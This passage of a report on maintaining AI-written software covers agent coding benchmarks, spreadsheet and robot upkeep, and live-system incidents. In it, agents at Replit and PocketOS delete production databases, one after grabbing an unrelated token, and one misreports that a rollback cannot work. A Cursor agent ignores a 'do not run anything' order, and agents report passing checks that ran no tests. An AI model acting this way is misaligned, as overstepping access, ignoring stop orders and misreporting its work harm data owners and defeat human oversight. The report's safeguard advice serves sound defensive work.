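| Agent's own code at the start | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails at least one earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
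| All pairs | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |

The loss came from test failures that the agents inherited from their own earlier work. About two-thirds of the starting points already had such a failure, and the agents almost never repaired one. Part of this is due to the scoring, which counts an old failure against the new run even though the agents couldn't see the hidden tests that would have revealed it. But old failures also got in the way of new work. When only the new task was counted, the agents' success rate was 7.6 percentage points lower from these starting points than from the developers' code.

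In one sequence, an agent had to make a program accept text as well as a file. Its code lost the line endings when splitting the text into lines, and failed the hidden tests. When the next task called for a similar feature, the agent found its earlier code, reused the faulty method and failed again. The same agent solved the second task when it started from the developers' code instead of its own.

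The disadvantage disappeared in cases where the agents' code passed all earlier tests, even after the researchers removed the few tasks that an earlier change had already solved. On the new task alone, the data are still consistent with a disadvantage of up to 3.8 points.

However, the sequences were short, and half of the developers' changes altered 17 lines or fewer, so untidy code had little opportunity to cause trouble. One case suggests how it could. An agent had to make a scheduling library work with a newer version of Python. The project's developer had fixed the problem for the whole file, while the agent fixed only the lines that the task used. Both versions passed the tests for that change and the next. But code added later relied on the developer's general fix, so 8 of 10 tests failed on the agent's version.

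### Regressions over months of changes

Chen and colleagues' benchmark, SWE-CI, covers longer periods. In each of its 100 tasks, agents start with an old version of a real project and work toward a later one, on average 233 days and 71 recorded changes later. In each of up to 20 rounds, one agent studies the failing tests and describes up to five improvements, a second agent edits the code, and a separate program then runs the tests.

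The score measures how much of the gap between the two versions the agents have closed. If the old version passes 40 tests and the later one passes 60, code that passes 50 has closed half the gap and scores 0.5. If the agents break the code and only 30 tests pass, they have lost a quarter of the original 40 and score −0.25.

The benchmark then averages the scores from all rounds. Round *i* has weight γⁱ, so a γ above 1 makes later rounds count for more. Here are two imaginary agents working on the same project:

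| Tests passing | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Score with γ = 1 | Score with γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 56 | 52 | 50 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Agent B | 46 | 52 | 58 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

Agent A makes quick progress and then breaks some of what it built, while agent B improves steadily. If the three rounds are weighted equally, A scores slightly higher. With γ = 2, the rounds have weights of 2, 4 and 8, and B scores much higher.

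Chen and colleagues tested 20 models from eight companies. Most avoided regressions entirely in fewer than a quarter of the tasks, and only two, both versions of Claude Opus, did so in more than half. Newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same company, and the gains were largest among models released in 2026. Today's models would therefore probably do better still.

The rules also made regressions more likely than in ordinary work, because the agent that edited the code was not allowed to run tests. It therefore couldn't notice that it had broken something and fix it before the round ended.

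### Code that grows more tangled

In SWE-Maintain and SWE-CI, agents start with a project whose structure people have already designed. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), agents start from nothing and extend their own programs. The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 stages in total. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python code, and later stages add other programming languages and automatic corrections. An agent that wrote Python-specific rules throughout the program in the first stage may have to rewrite much of it in the second. At each stage, the agent sees the new requirements and its existing code but not the tests.

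The benchmark measures two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match known wasteful patterns. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions with many branches, defined as those with more than 10 independent paths. The benchmark calculates each function's complexity as *C* × √*L*, where *C* is the number of independent paths through the function and *L* is its number of lines.

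For example, an invoice routine with 20 paths and 100 lines has a weight of 20 × 10 = 200. Ten small functions with 4 paths and 25 lines each have a weight of 20 apiece, or 200 in total. A program made up of these eleven functions has an erosion of 0.5.

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, and none completed a whole problem. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of stages. This measure is strict because the tests from earlier stages still count, so one missed edge case can fail every later stage. GPT-5.5 passed the core tests, which cover what the requirements explicitly describe, at 66.8% of stages.

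Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, the main function of a program written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. On average, the agents' code was 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 open-source Python projects. Erosion also rose in 53% of those projects, but much more slowly. Small new programs and established projects are not strictly comparable, but that is less likely to explain the difference in growth.

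Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark, lists results for later models on its *SlopCode Bench* page. The table shows each model at the highest reasoning setting listed for it.

| Code written by | Stages with every test passed | Stages with core tests passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 16.3% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12.8% | 71.9% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
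| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13.3% | 72.5% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Human projects (average) | | | 0.34 | 0.19 |

The later models write less redundant code, and GPT-6 Astra's verbosity is below the human average. Erosion and the share of stages at which everything works have hardly changed.

### Whether poor structure causes the failures

All three benchmarks found that agents often break or fail to preserve earlier work. It is less clear that tangled code is the reason.

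Chen and colleagues compared the models' code with the human version on tasks that the models had solved. Fifteen of the 20 models did better than people on a check of surface style, such as line length and naming, but all 20 did worse on a maintainability index that takes complexity into account. The models also changed fewer lines, which Chen and colleagues interpret as too little work on the code's structure. The models' code was more complex, but the comparison doesn't establish that this complexity caused their regressions.

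An experiment by Orlanski and colleagues gives some evidence against that explanation. They instructed models to avoid a list of wasteful and over-engineered patterns. GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the human average, but the share of stages at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. If tangled code had been the main obstacle, tidier code should have raised the pass rate. However, the instructions may have had other effects, such as discouraging checks that the program needed, and most of the models' code still got worse as the stages went on.

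In SWE-Maintain, Pan and colleagues looked at six properties of the agents' earlier changes, including their size and complexity. None predicted when an agent would fail when starting from its own code but succeed when starting from the developers' code. Only 36 such cases occurred among the starting points that passed all earlier tests, so the analysis could have missed a moderate effect.

People may find untidy code harder to work with than agents do. *Echoes of AI* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which developers extended existing programs by hand. Those who started with AI-assisted code were at most slightly faster, and the difference was statistically unreliable. The trial covered assistants that help a programmer, not agents that write most of the program.

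Writing working code and designing it well seem to be partly separate abilities. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) describes another benchmark, on which GPT-5.5 solved 56.8% of the tasks, but only 15.9% when the solution also had to meet design standards. Claude Fable 5 solved fewer tasks (46.5%) but met the design standards on more of them (29.1%).

Bad structure may still matter over years of changes, a timescale none of these benchmarks covers. For now, there is much stronger evidence that unrepaired failures harm later work than that bad structure does. A company with limited time should therefore keep its old tests passing before it works on improving structure.

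### Spreadsheets and office robots

Long before language models existed, office staff built automations that other people struggled to maintain, most commonly spreadsheets. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) collects the results of 85 detailed inspections of spreadsheets in use, which found errors in 94% of the spreadsheets. Most of the inspections were commercial audits, so the spreadsheets may not have been typical, and some of the errors may have been minor.

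In laboratory studies, people made mistakes in an average of 3.9% of spreadsheet cells. A final figure often depends on many cells, so even this low rate can make an error likely. If a total depends on 25 cells and errors are independent, the chance that at least one cell is wrong is 1 − 0.961²⁵, or about 63%. In experiments, people who inspected spreadsheets found about 60% of the errors on average. Panko also reports that developers and companies are highly overconfident about the accuracy of their spreadsheets.

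People also keep using spreadsheets after the original authors have stopped working on them. Hermans, Pinzger and van Deursen (2010), in *Supporting Professional Spreadsheet Users by Generating Leveled Dataflow Diagrams*, interviewed 27 employees of Robeco, a Dutch asset manager. The average spreadsheet at Robeco had been in use for more than five years and had 13 users. Of the employees, 85% often passed spreadsheets on to colleagues, and 70% had difficulty understanding ones they received. They needed to know basic things, such as which cells were for input and how the sheets were connected.

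Written explanations would help, but *A Pilot Study Exploring Spreadsheet Risk in Scientific Research* (2017) found that nearly a third of the researchers it surveyed did not document their spreadsheets at all. Old files also pile up. *A Case Study of Spreadsheet Use within the Finance and Academic Registry* (2019) counted more than 39,000 stored spreadsheets in two units of one university. Staff said few of their major spreadsheets lasted more than two years, which suggests most of the stored files were redundant.

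Robotic process automation had a different weakness because it depended on other companies' software. *UFO2* (2025) points out that even a small update, such as a reordered button or a renamed menu, can break a script without raising an alarm. Modern tools can handle some of these changes, such as a moved field, but not all. *Robotic Process Automation* (2020), a literature review, cites a study that describes the robots as cheap to introduce but potentially costly and tedious to maintain.

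Surveys of companies that used these robots agree that breakdowns were common:

- In a 2019 survey by Pega, 87% of respondents had some robot failures, and 41% said that managing the robots took more time and resources than expected.
- A 2019 study by the research firm Forrester found that robots broke at least weekly at 45% of firms, according to Naviant's *Centralized Automation, Resiliency, and Low-Maintenance Bots Pave the Way to RPA Success*.
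- In a 2022 survey, 69% of respondents had a broken robot at least once a week, and 41% said that a repair took more than five hours, according to IDM's *Broken Bots challenge RPA users*.

Software vendors ran or paid for all three surveys and had products to sell to dissatisfied customers, so the exact rates deserve some caution.

Sellers of these robots often promised that office staff could build them without programmers. But according to InApps, 79% of the firms in the Forrester study found they needed advanced programming skills. Language models bring office staff much closer to doing without programmers. A clerk can now describe an invoice workflow in ordinary English and get one that runs.

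But the clerk may not be able to read the code. The author of a spreadsheet wrote the formulas and can click on a cell to see one, while a clerk who asked a model for the refund routine wrote none of it. When an update to the accounting software breaks the workflow, the clerk can ask an agent to repair it, but can judge the repair only by its results. A colleague who takes over the workflow will know even less, much like the employees at Robeco. Since neither of them can check the code, they depend on tests and rules written in terms they understand.

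### What good upkeep involves

The most useful habit is to run all the old tests before accepting any change, not just the tests for the new request. Pan and colleagues recommend this to companies and agent designers. Agents can already run a test suite and repair what they broke if they can find the tests in the project. Each change should therefore add its own tests to the suite. For example, after somebody corrects the refund routine, the $100 refund example stays in the suite permanently.

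An old test should fail when the requirement it checks has changed. For example, when the company lowers its procurement limit to $25,000, a test that expects a $30,000 invoice to skip procurement is out of date. An agent can propose the correction, but someone who knows the rule should approve it, because an agent allowed to edit old tests freely can also hide a regression.

Old tests may miss changes in outside systems. Many use a stored reply from the accounting software so that they run quickly, and they will keep passing after the real software starts to reply differently. The test invoices that check the alerts can also reveal such changes if they go through the real connections.

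Each automation also needs a named owner, who receives the alerts, answers questions about the rules and finds a successor before changing jobs. An agent can make most repairs, but it can't decide what the company's rules should be. An owner who can't read code should know which programmer to call.

A company also needs an inventory, because it can't maintain automations that it doesn't know about. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development reported that it had 14 software robots in use that saved 13,644 hours of work a year. According to Federal Times, the department's inspector general found only seven in use, saving 1,015 hours. An entry for the invoice workflow might look like this:

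| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Pay supplier invoices that match an order and a receipt |
| Owner and deputy | Head of accounts payable; senior accounts clerk |
| Systems it can reach | Invoice mailbox, accounting software, Slack |
| Accounts and passwords it uses | One account that can post invoices but not change bank details |
| Where the rules and tests are | The project's "rules" and "tests" folders |
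| Last successful run and last review | 4 December 2026; 1 October 2026 |
| When to retire it | When the new purchasing system goes live |

An agent with suitable access could draft much of this by searching for scheduled jobs and reading their code. The owner has to confirm the purpose, because code can contain an outdated limit with no sign that the company has changed it.

The reasons for the rules should be written down too. If the rules state only that prices may differ by 8%, a later reader can't tell whether that figure came from a contract or a guess. *Design Docs Are All You Need* (2026) goes further and treats plain-language documents as the lasting record, from which agents can regenerate the code. New code replaces the old only after its results match references that people built by hand. This could suit owners who can't read code, but regenerated code may behave differently wherever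 the documents don't specify its behavior, so the references have to cover those cases.

Written instructions can also become outdated, and agents tend to follow them anyway. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) studied the files that tell a coding agent how to work on a project. One file gave a test command for a folder that the developers had since moved. Agents used the outdated command in 78 of 80 runs. In 19 of the 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the agent's first check of its repair ran no tests, though the system often reported that the command had succeeded.

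The agents recovered and fixed the bug in nearly every run, so the final results didn't reveal the problem. But no agent corrected the instruction file, so the next one would meet the same obstacle. Agents can find such errors when asked. Mehtiyev and colleagues found their examples with a script that looked for missing folders, followed by reviews from Claude and Codex. A company could schedule a similar search every month and have the owner approve the corrections.

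Finally, the owner should retire automations that nobody uses. An agent can list those that haven't run for months, but some may still be needed, such as a workflow that runs only at the end of the financial year. It is safer to switch a workflow off first and delete it only after the next time it could be needed has passed.

A retired automation's access has to be removed as well. The GSA Office of Inspector General, which audits the agency that manages US government property and purchasing, found that the agency had no process for removing the access of retired robots, which kept access to systems and data they no longer needed. An old invoice workflow with a working password could pose the same risk, even if it no longer processes invoices.

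## Limiting and reversing damage in live systems

Unused code left in a live system can be dangerous. On 1 August 2012, an incomplete software update at the US trading firm Knight Capital reactivated a function that the firm had stopped using nine years earlier. Knight lost more than $460 million. The case predates language models, but recent accidents with AI agents involved several of the same weaknesses.

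### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. An old function called Power Peg counted the shares traded so that the router would stop once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step elsewhere in the router's code without retesting Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete.

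In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to start. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician did not install it on one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written rule requiring a check.

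The exchange's programme began on 1 August. Seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg, which sent orders endlessly. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't own.

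From 8:01 that morning until the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Knight also had no automatic stop. The account where the unwanted trades collected had a limit of $2 million, but no software enforced it. At the average rate that morning, the position would have passed $2 million in about a second. Senior staff saw the position growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't display the limits, fell behind when trading was heavy and couldn't block orders. Comparing the orders entering the router with those leaving it would have exposed the fault, but Knight had no such check.

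Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made things worse because Power Peg was still on those servers and the reused flag now started it there too. Going back to an earlier version is normally the safe choice, but Knight's was safe only if no order carried the flag, and nobody had tested it under the new conditions.

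The router had far more authority than it needed to fill 212 small orders, and it traded much faster than people could work out what was wrong. Knight later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement of its rule on controlling market access.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, whose product lets people build software by describing it. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing in the live system was supposed to change, but Fortune reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

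The details come mainly from Lemkin's social media posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted live data while working in development and called this "unacceptable". The agent told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data. Replit then began separating development databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan.

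The other deletion happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Crane, published an account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a little over 30 hours later, before anyone knew whether the data could be recovered. A Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a problem with a credential. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the live database.

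Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also delete data. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found the token and made the deletion, but differs from Crane on two points:

- Crane wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited to particular tasks or environments. Abdelwahab replies that tokens for a single project or environment existed, but concedes that the process of creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.
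- Crane wrote that the newest backup PocketOS could recover was three months old, because Railway kept the others in the deleted volume. Abdelwahab describes separate off-site backups for disasters and reports that Railway recovered all the data. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery.

Even a full recovery didn't undo all the harm. Crane describes rental firms that had no record of customers' bookings when the customers arrived to collect their cars on Saturday morning.

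Railway's dashboard already let customers undo a deletion for 48 hours, but its API, the interface that other programs use, deleted data immediately. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on the company's support forum, another customer asks for help after losing a volume on 13 April, and a Railway employee replies that deletion through the API is immediate and permanent. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API after the PocketOS case, according to its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026).

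Both agents produced apologies, which the press and Crane quoted at length. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. That may be right, but a model writes such an explanation after the event, in answer to a question, so it is weaker evidence than a log of the commands. Replit's agent was wrong about the rollback.

### The disputed incidents at Amazon

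AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, has a tool called Cost Explorer that shows customers what they are spending. In December 2025, the tool stopped working in part of China. The Financial Times reported, according to Reuters, that the interruption lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. The agent reportedly chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

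Amazon called the interruption brief and blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. AWS told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

These explanations are compatible, since the agent may have chosen the deletion and the engineer's role may have allowed it. Amazon did not dispute the deletion in its published reply. After the deletion, Amazon began requiring a colleague's review for access to production, which suggests that one engineer could previously make such a change alone.

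The two sides also disagree about a second outage. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". But The Decoder quotes an Amazon statement that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", which does not rule out a smaller internal outage.

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping website and app were down for nearly six hours, and customers couldn't pay or see prices. Amazon blamed a faulty software deployment, but the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* described an internal briefing note that listed new uses of generative AI among the factors in recent incidents. According to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), the newspaper also reported that senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues.

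Amazon denied introducing any new approval requirement for engineers who use AI tools. It said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said that its systems had allowed the error to have a "broader impact than it should have".

The evidence that Amazon tightened its controls in general is stronger. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites internal documents, obtained by CNBC, in which Amazon promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the shop. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* puts the number of systems affected at about 335. A temporary rule for every change to those systems, whether or not the engineer used AI, would be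 consistent with both the documents and Amazon's denial. Roytburg also relays the Financial Times' report that somebody deleted a reference to "GenAI-assisted changes" from a meeting document before the meeting, though the deletion doesn't establish whether the reference was accurate.

| Case | Trigger | Authority held | Missing barrier | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | An update missed one server | Orders without an enforced limit | Automatic stop | Removing the new code spread the fault |
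| Replit, July 2025 | The agent ran commands during a code freeze | Write access to live data | Separate development and live databases | Lemkin recovered the data |
| AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025 | The agent reportedly deleted the environment; Amazon blames access settings | A role with broader permissions than expected | A second person's review | Reportedly 13 hours; "brief", according to Amazon |
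| Amazon's shop, March 2026 (the one incident it links to an AI tool) | An engineer followed wrong advice | Not public | A limit on how far an error could spread | Not public |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | The agent tried to fix a credential problem | A token for the whole hosting account | A delay before deletion through the API | Full, after more than 30 hours |

### Two outages without an agent

Ordinary automation can do far more damage than any of these agents did. On 19 and 20 October 2025, a fault in one AWS region disrupted many services for about 14 and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the fault to the software that maintains the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on.

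One program regularly wrote new plans for which addresses to use, and three copies of a second program applied them. Before starting, each copy checked that its plan was newer than the one in force. That night, one copy was unusually slow, and while it worked, another copy applied a much newer plan. The slow copy's check was by then out of date, so it overwrote the newer plan with its old one. The faster copy then deleted old plans, including the one now in use, which removed every address. The software couldn't repair this, so engineers had to fix it by hand.

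The slow copy's check, like an outdated invoice approval, was no longer valid when the copy acted on it. The remedy in both cases is to check again at the moment of acting.

Fixing the addresses took under three hours, but the outage continued. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had a backlog so large that its tasks expired before it could finish them. AWS had no established recovery procedure for this, and engineers tried several remedies before limiting incoming work and restarting some machines.

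The Microsoft outage of November 2026 left business customers without email and other services for about 24 hours. Microsoft insisted that AI had not caused it, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a Windows defect that made the servers handling email traffic unresponsive under heavy load. A July update introduced the defect, which did no visible harm until planned maintenance, extra traffic from Teams and peak hours in North America coincided.

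Before servers began failing in Microsoft's Outlook outage, maintenance had cut capacity by 14%, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026). If traffic stayed the same, each remaining server would carry about 16% more load. When servers failed, the system automatically moved their traffic to others, and eventually more than 80% of the affected servers stopped responding. Endicott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* that a system meant to contain such failures also failed.

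### Why nobody knows the failure rate of AI-written code

Public incident reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate because they give neither the number of failures nor the number of changes that could have failed. AWS promises a public summary only when an event has broad and significant customer impact, and The Stack counts about one such summary a year. The Cost Explorer incident fell well below that threshold and became public only because employees talked to a newspaper.

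Reports of agents deleting data have the opposite bias, because dramatic stories spread widely. They can also be inaccurate. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, lists "significant data loss", although Railway reports that it recovered everything. Anyone counting cases would also have to decide whether to include those in which an engineer followed bad advice from an AI tool.

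*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a survey of 300 engineering leaders at large US and UK companies, 81% of whom said their organisation had experienced an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the past six months. Undo, which sells debugging software, ran the survey. Even if the answers are accurate, 81% is the share of companies with at least one incident, and a company that makes enough changes will almost certainly have one.

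If each AI-assisted change has the same independent chance *p* of causing an incident, a company that makes *n* changes has at least one incident with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This probability is 81% when *p* is about 1 in 600 and each company makes 1,000 changes, or when *p* is about 1 in 60,000 and each makes 100,000. The survey result is consistent with both. It also lacks a comparison with changes people wrote without AI, which also cause outages.

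Studies of reverted pull requests come closer to measuring a failure rate, because they count all accepted changes. A company could get a better estimate from its own records if it noted how each change was made, how risky it was and whether it led to an incident. It could then compare AI-assisted changes with similar ones made by hand.

### Separate systems, narrow credentials and protected backups

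A company can limit the damage an agent's failure can do without knowing how often the agent fails. Suppose it wants an agent to correct the refund routine in its invoice workflow. The first step is to give the agent a test system with its own database, made-up bank details and no connection to the bank.

Test data, like test software, has to be kept separate from live systems. In October 2011, Knight ran a weekend recovery test with test data, and a trading desk mistakenly kept using that data when the market opened on Monday. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It then fixed the system involved without considering whether its other systems could also send wrong orders.

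PocketOS had a separate staging environment, but the agent could reach a token that worked outside it. So the second step is to narrow the credentials, following the principle of least privilege. The finished workflow needs only a credential that can post invoices and prepare payments. Somebody should also search the project's files for old tokens and remove them, because an agent can use any credential it can read. Abdelwahab recommends connections with short-lived tokens that are never stored on disk. Permission checks on individual actions also help, but they sometimes miss dangerous actions, and a narrow credential limits the damage when that happens.

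The third step is to keep backups where neither the agent nor the workflow can delete them, preferably in a separate account with a different password. A copy in the same storage volume protects against a bad edit but is lost if the volume is deleted. The backups also have to be recent. Crane first restored a three-month-old copy and then spent a day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

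A delay gives similar protection with few drawbacks. Railway now waits 48 hours before making a deletion final, so even one that took nine seconds can be undone within that time. A company could hold approved payments overnight before sending them to the bank, so that someone who notices a fault in the afternoon can still cancel that day's payments.

### Releasing to a small share first

The fourth step is a staged release, in which the new version handles a small share of the real work before the rest. If it goes wrong, most customers or suppliers won't encounter the fault. Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'* quotes a report on Amazon's internal documents that described updates spreading widely because the systems distributing them lacked suitable safeguards.

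The small share of work given to the new version has to include the cases that matter. Knight installed its code server by server over several days, but the exchange's programme hadn't started, so those stages couldn't test how the servers would handle its orders. A staged release could leave the refund routine untested in the same way. If the company handles 2,000 documents a week and gives the new version 5% of them, that version processes 100 a week. With one refund in every 200 documents, the company would need about six weeks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Starting with suppliers that often send refunds would be quicker.

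A small release also can't reveal a fault that appears only under heavy load. Testing may miss it too if the test machines differ from the live ones. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* reports that Microsoft's newer servers were more vulnerable to the defect than those in its test labs.

### Stopping automatically, and stopping by hand

The fifth step is an automatic halt, which has to block further actions and not just send an alert. For the invoice workflow, one rule might stop all payments when the day's total reaches twice the usual amount. That would catch a fault that pays every invoice three times but would probably miss a routine that occasionally overpays by $100. A second rule could stop any payment that exceeds the supplier's invoices minus its refunds. The halt has to calculate that amount separately, because using the faulty routine's total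 would repeat the mistake.

The mechanism that halts the workflow should run outside it, with a credential that the agent can't change. Someone also has to test that the mechanism works.

Automatic responses can also do damage. During the DynamoDB outage, health checks wrongly marked working equipment as faulty and removed it from service, until engineers switched off the automatic response. AWS is now adding a limit on how much capacity this response can remove. Pausing payments is fairly safe because a few hours' delay rarely does much harm, but automatically deleting suspicious payments would be riskier.

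People also need a way to stop a run, because no set of rules covers every fault. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in October 2026 that companies should treat advanced models like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or be compromised. An authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026).

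A manual stop would have been little use at PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds. At Knight, a clear rule about when to disconnect the router could have made the 45-minute incident much shorter. A manual stop therefore works best for damage that builds up over time, such as repeated payments. Delays and narrow credentials are needed to limit damage that happens all at once.

A stop should also work when the agent ignores instructions. Crane describes an earlier case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. Revoking the agent's credentials or shutting down the harness is more reliable, but either can leave a task half done. For example, a payment may have been sent but not recorded, so someone has to compare the ledger with the bank's records before restarting the workflow.

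### Rehearsing the rollback

The last step is to practise returning to a working state. For the invoice workflow, the team could restore last night's backup to a separate system, check that the number of invoices and the total owed match the ledger, and time the process. The rehearsal should use the people and instructions that would be available in a real emergency. After its outage, AWS said it was building tests of the recovery process that had stalled.

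The team also needs to run the old code with current data and settings, which Knight never did. Suppose the new refund routine stores refunds as positive amounts with the label "refund", but the old one does not check the label. After a rollback, the old routine would treat each refund as another invoice and pay it. The team can avoid this by converting the data back first or by keeping the old format until it is sure of the new version.

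In a real incident, it is usually best to stop the harmful actions before looking for the cause. During an outage at Microsoft, the search for the cause was chaotic. Engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 chats because the data they needed was spread across several tracking systems, according to internal memos cited in *Microsoft Declares “Code Red” After Disastrous Outage* (Landymore, 2026). Microsoft now aims to resolve global incidents within an hour, partly by using more AI agents to find the cause.

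Agents can search logs much faster than people, but they can also point engineers at the wrong cause. In Undo's survey, 93% of leaders said that an AI hallucination had led to a wrong diagnosis, though a leader would need only one such case to say so. An agent can diagnose a problem by reading the logs, so it doesn't need permission to change the live system. Someone can then test its explanation before acting on it.

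Restoring the old code and data doesn't recover money the company has already paid out. If the faulty refund routine has been live for a month, the company has to ask each overpaid supplier to return the difference or deduct it from the next bill. To do that, it needs a record, kept outside the workflow, of every payment and which version of the routine calculated it.

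## Keeping people able to take over

To recover overpayments, staff first have to work out what each supplier should have received. If the workflow has matched the invoices for two years, the clerks who used to do it may have left or be out of practice. Stopping the workflow takes little skill, but staff need a good deal of it to find the fault and pay suppliers by hand in the meantime.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

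The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms and aircraft cockpits. Designers tend to regard human operators as unreliable and try to replace them, but can automate only the tasks they understand well enough. The operator has to do the rest, watch the automatic system, and take over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires more skill than routine work, because something unusual has usually gone wrong by then. But automation has removed the routine work that kept operators in practice. People remember best what they use often, and they learn which remedies work by trying them and seeing the results. Bainbridge warned that early automated plants relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience.

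An operator also needs to know what the system is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who responds to an alarm starts without that knowledge.

Watching the system all the time would help, but people do this badly. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even motivated people could not keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. An alarm can alert people to problems instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. *Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) reviews similar findings from other fields. For example, stock traders who switched from making trades to monitoring automated ones couldn't keep up in real time and missed some trades.

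Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The readings disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. (In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.)

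The French accident investigation agency's final report (BEA, 2012) found that valid speed readings returned within about a minute. By then, the co-pilot at the controls had pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed and stalled, and the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

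Lack of practice contributed to the accident, as the co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to use the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. But the investigators also listed the icing of the probes, the way the crew divided the work, and a cockpit that did not clearly show that the speed readings disagreed. The stall warning was also confusing because it stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers treated it as invalid, and could start again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response. More practice at flying by hand might have improved the pilots' first reactions, but it would not have corrected the warning.

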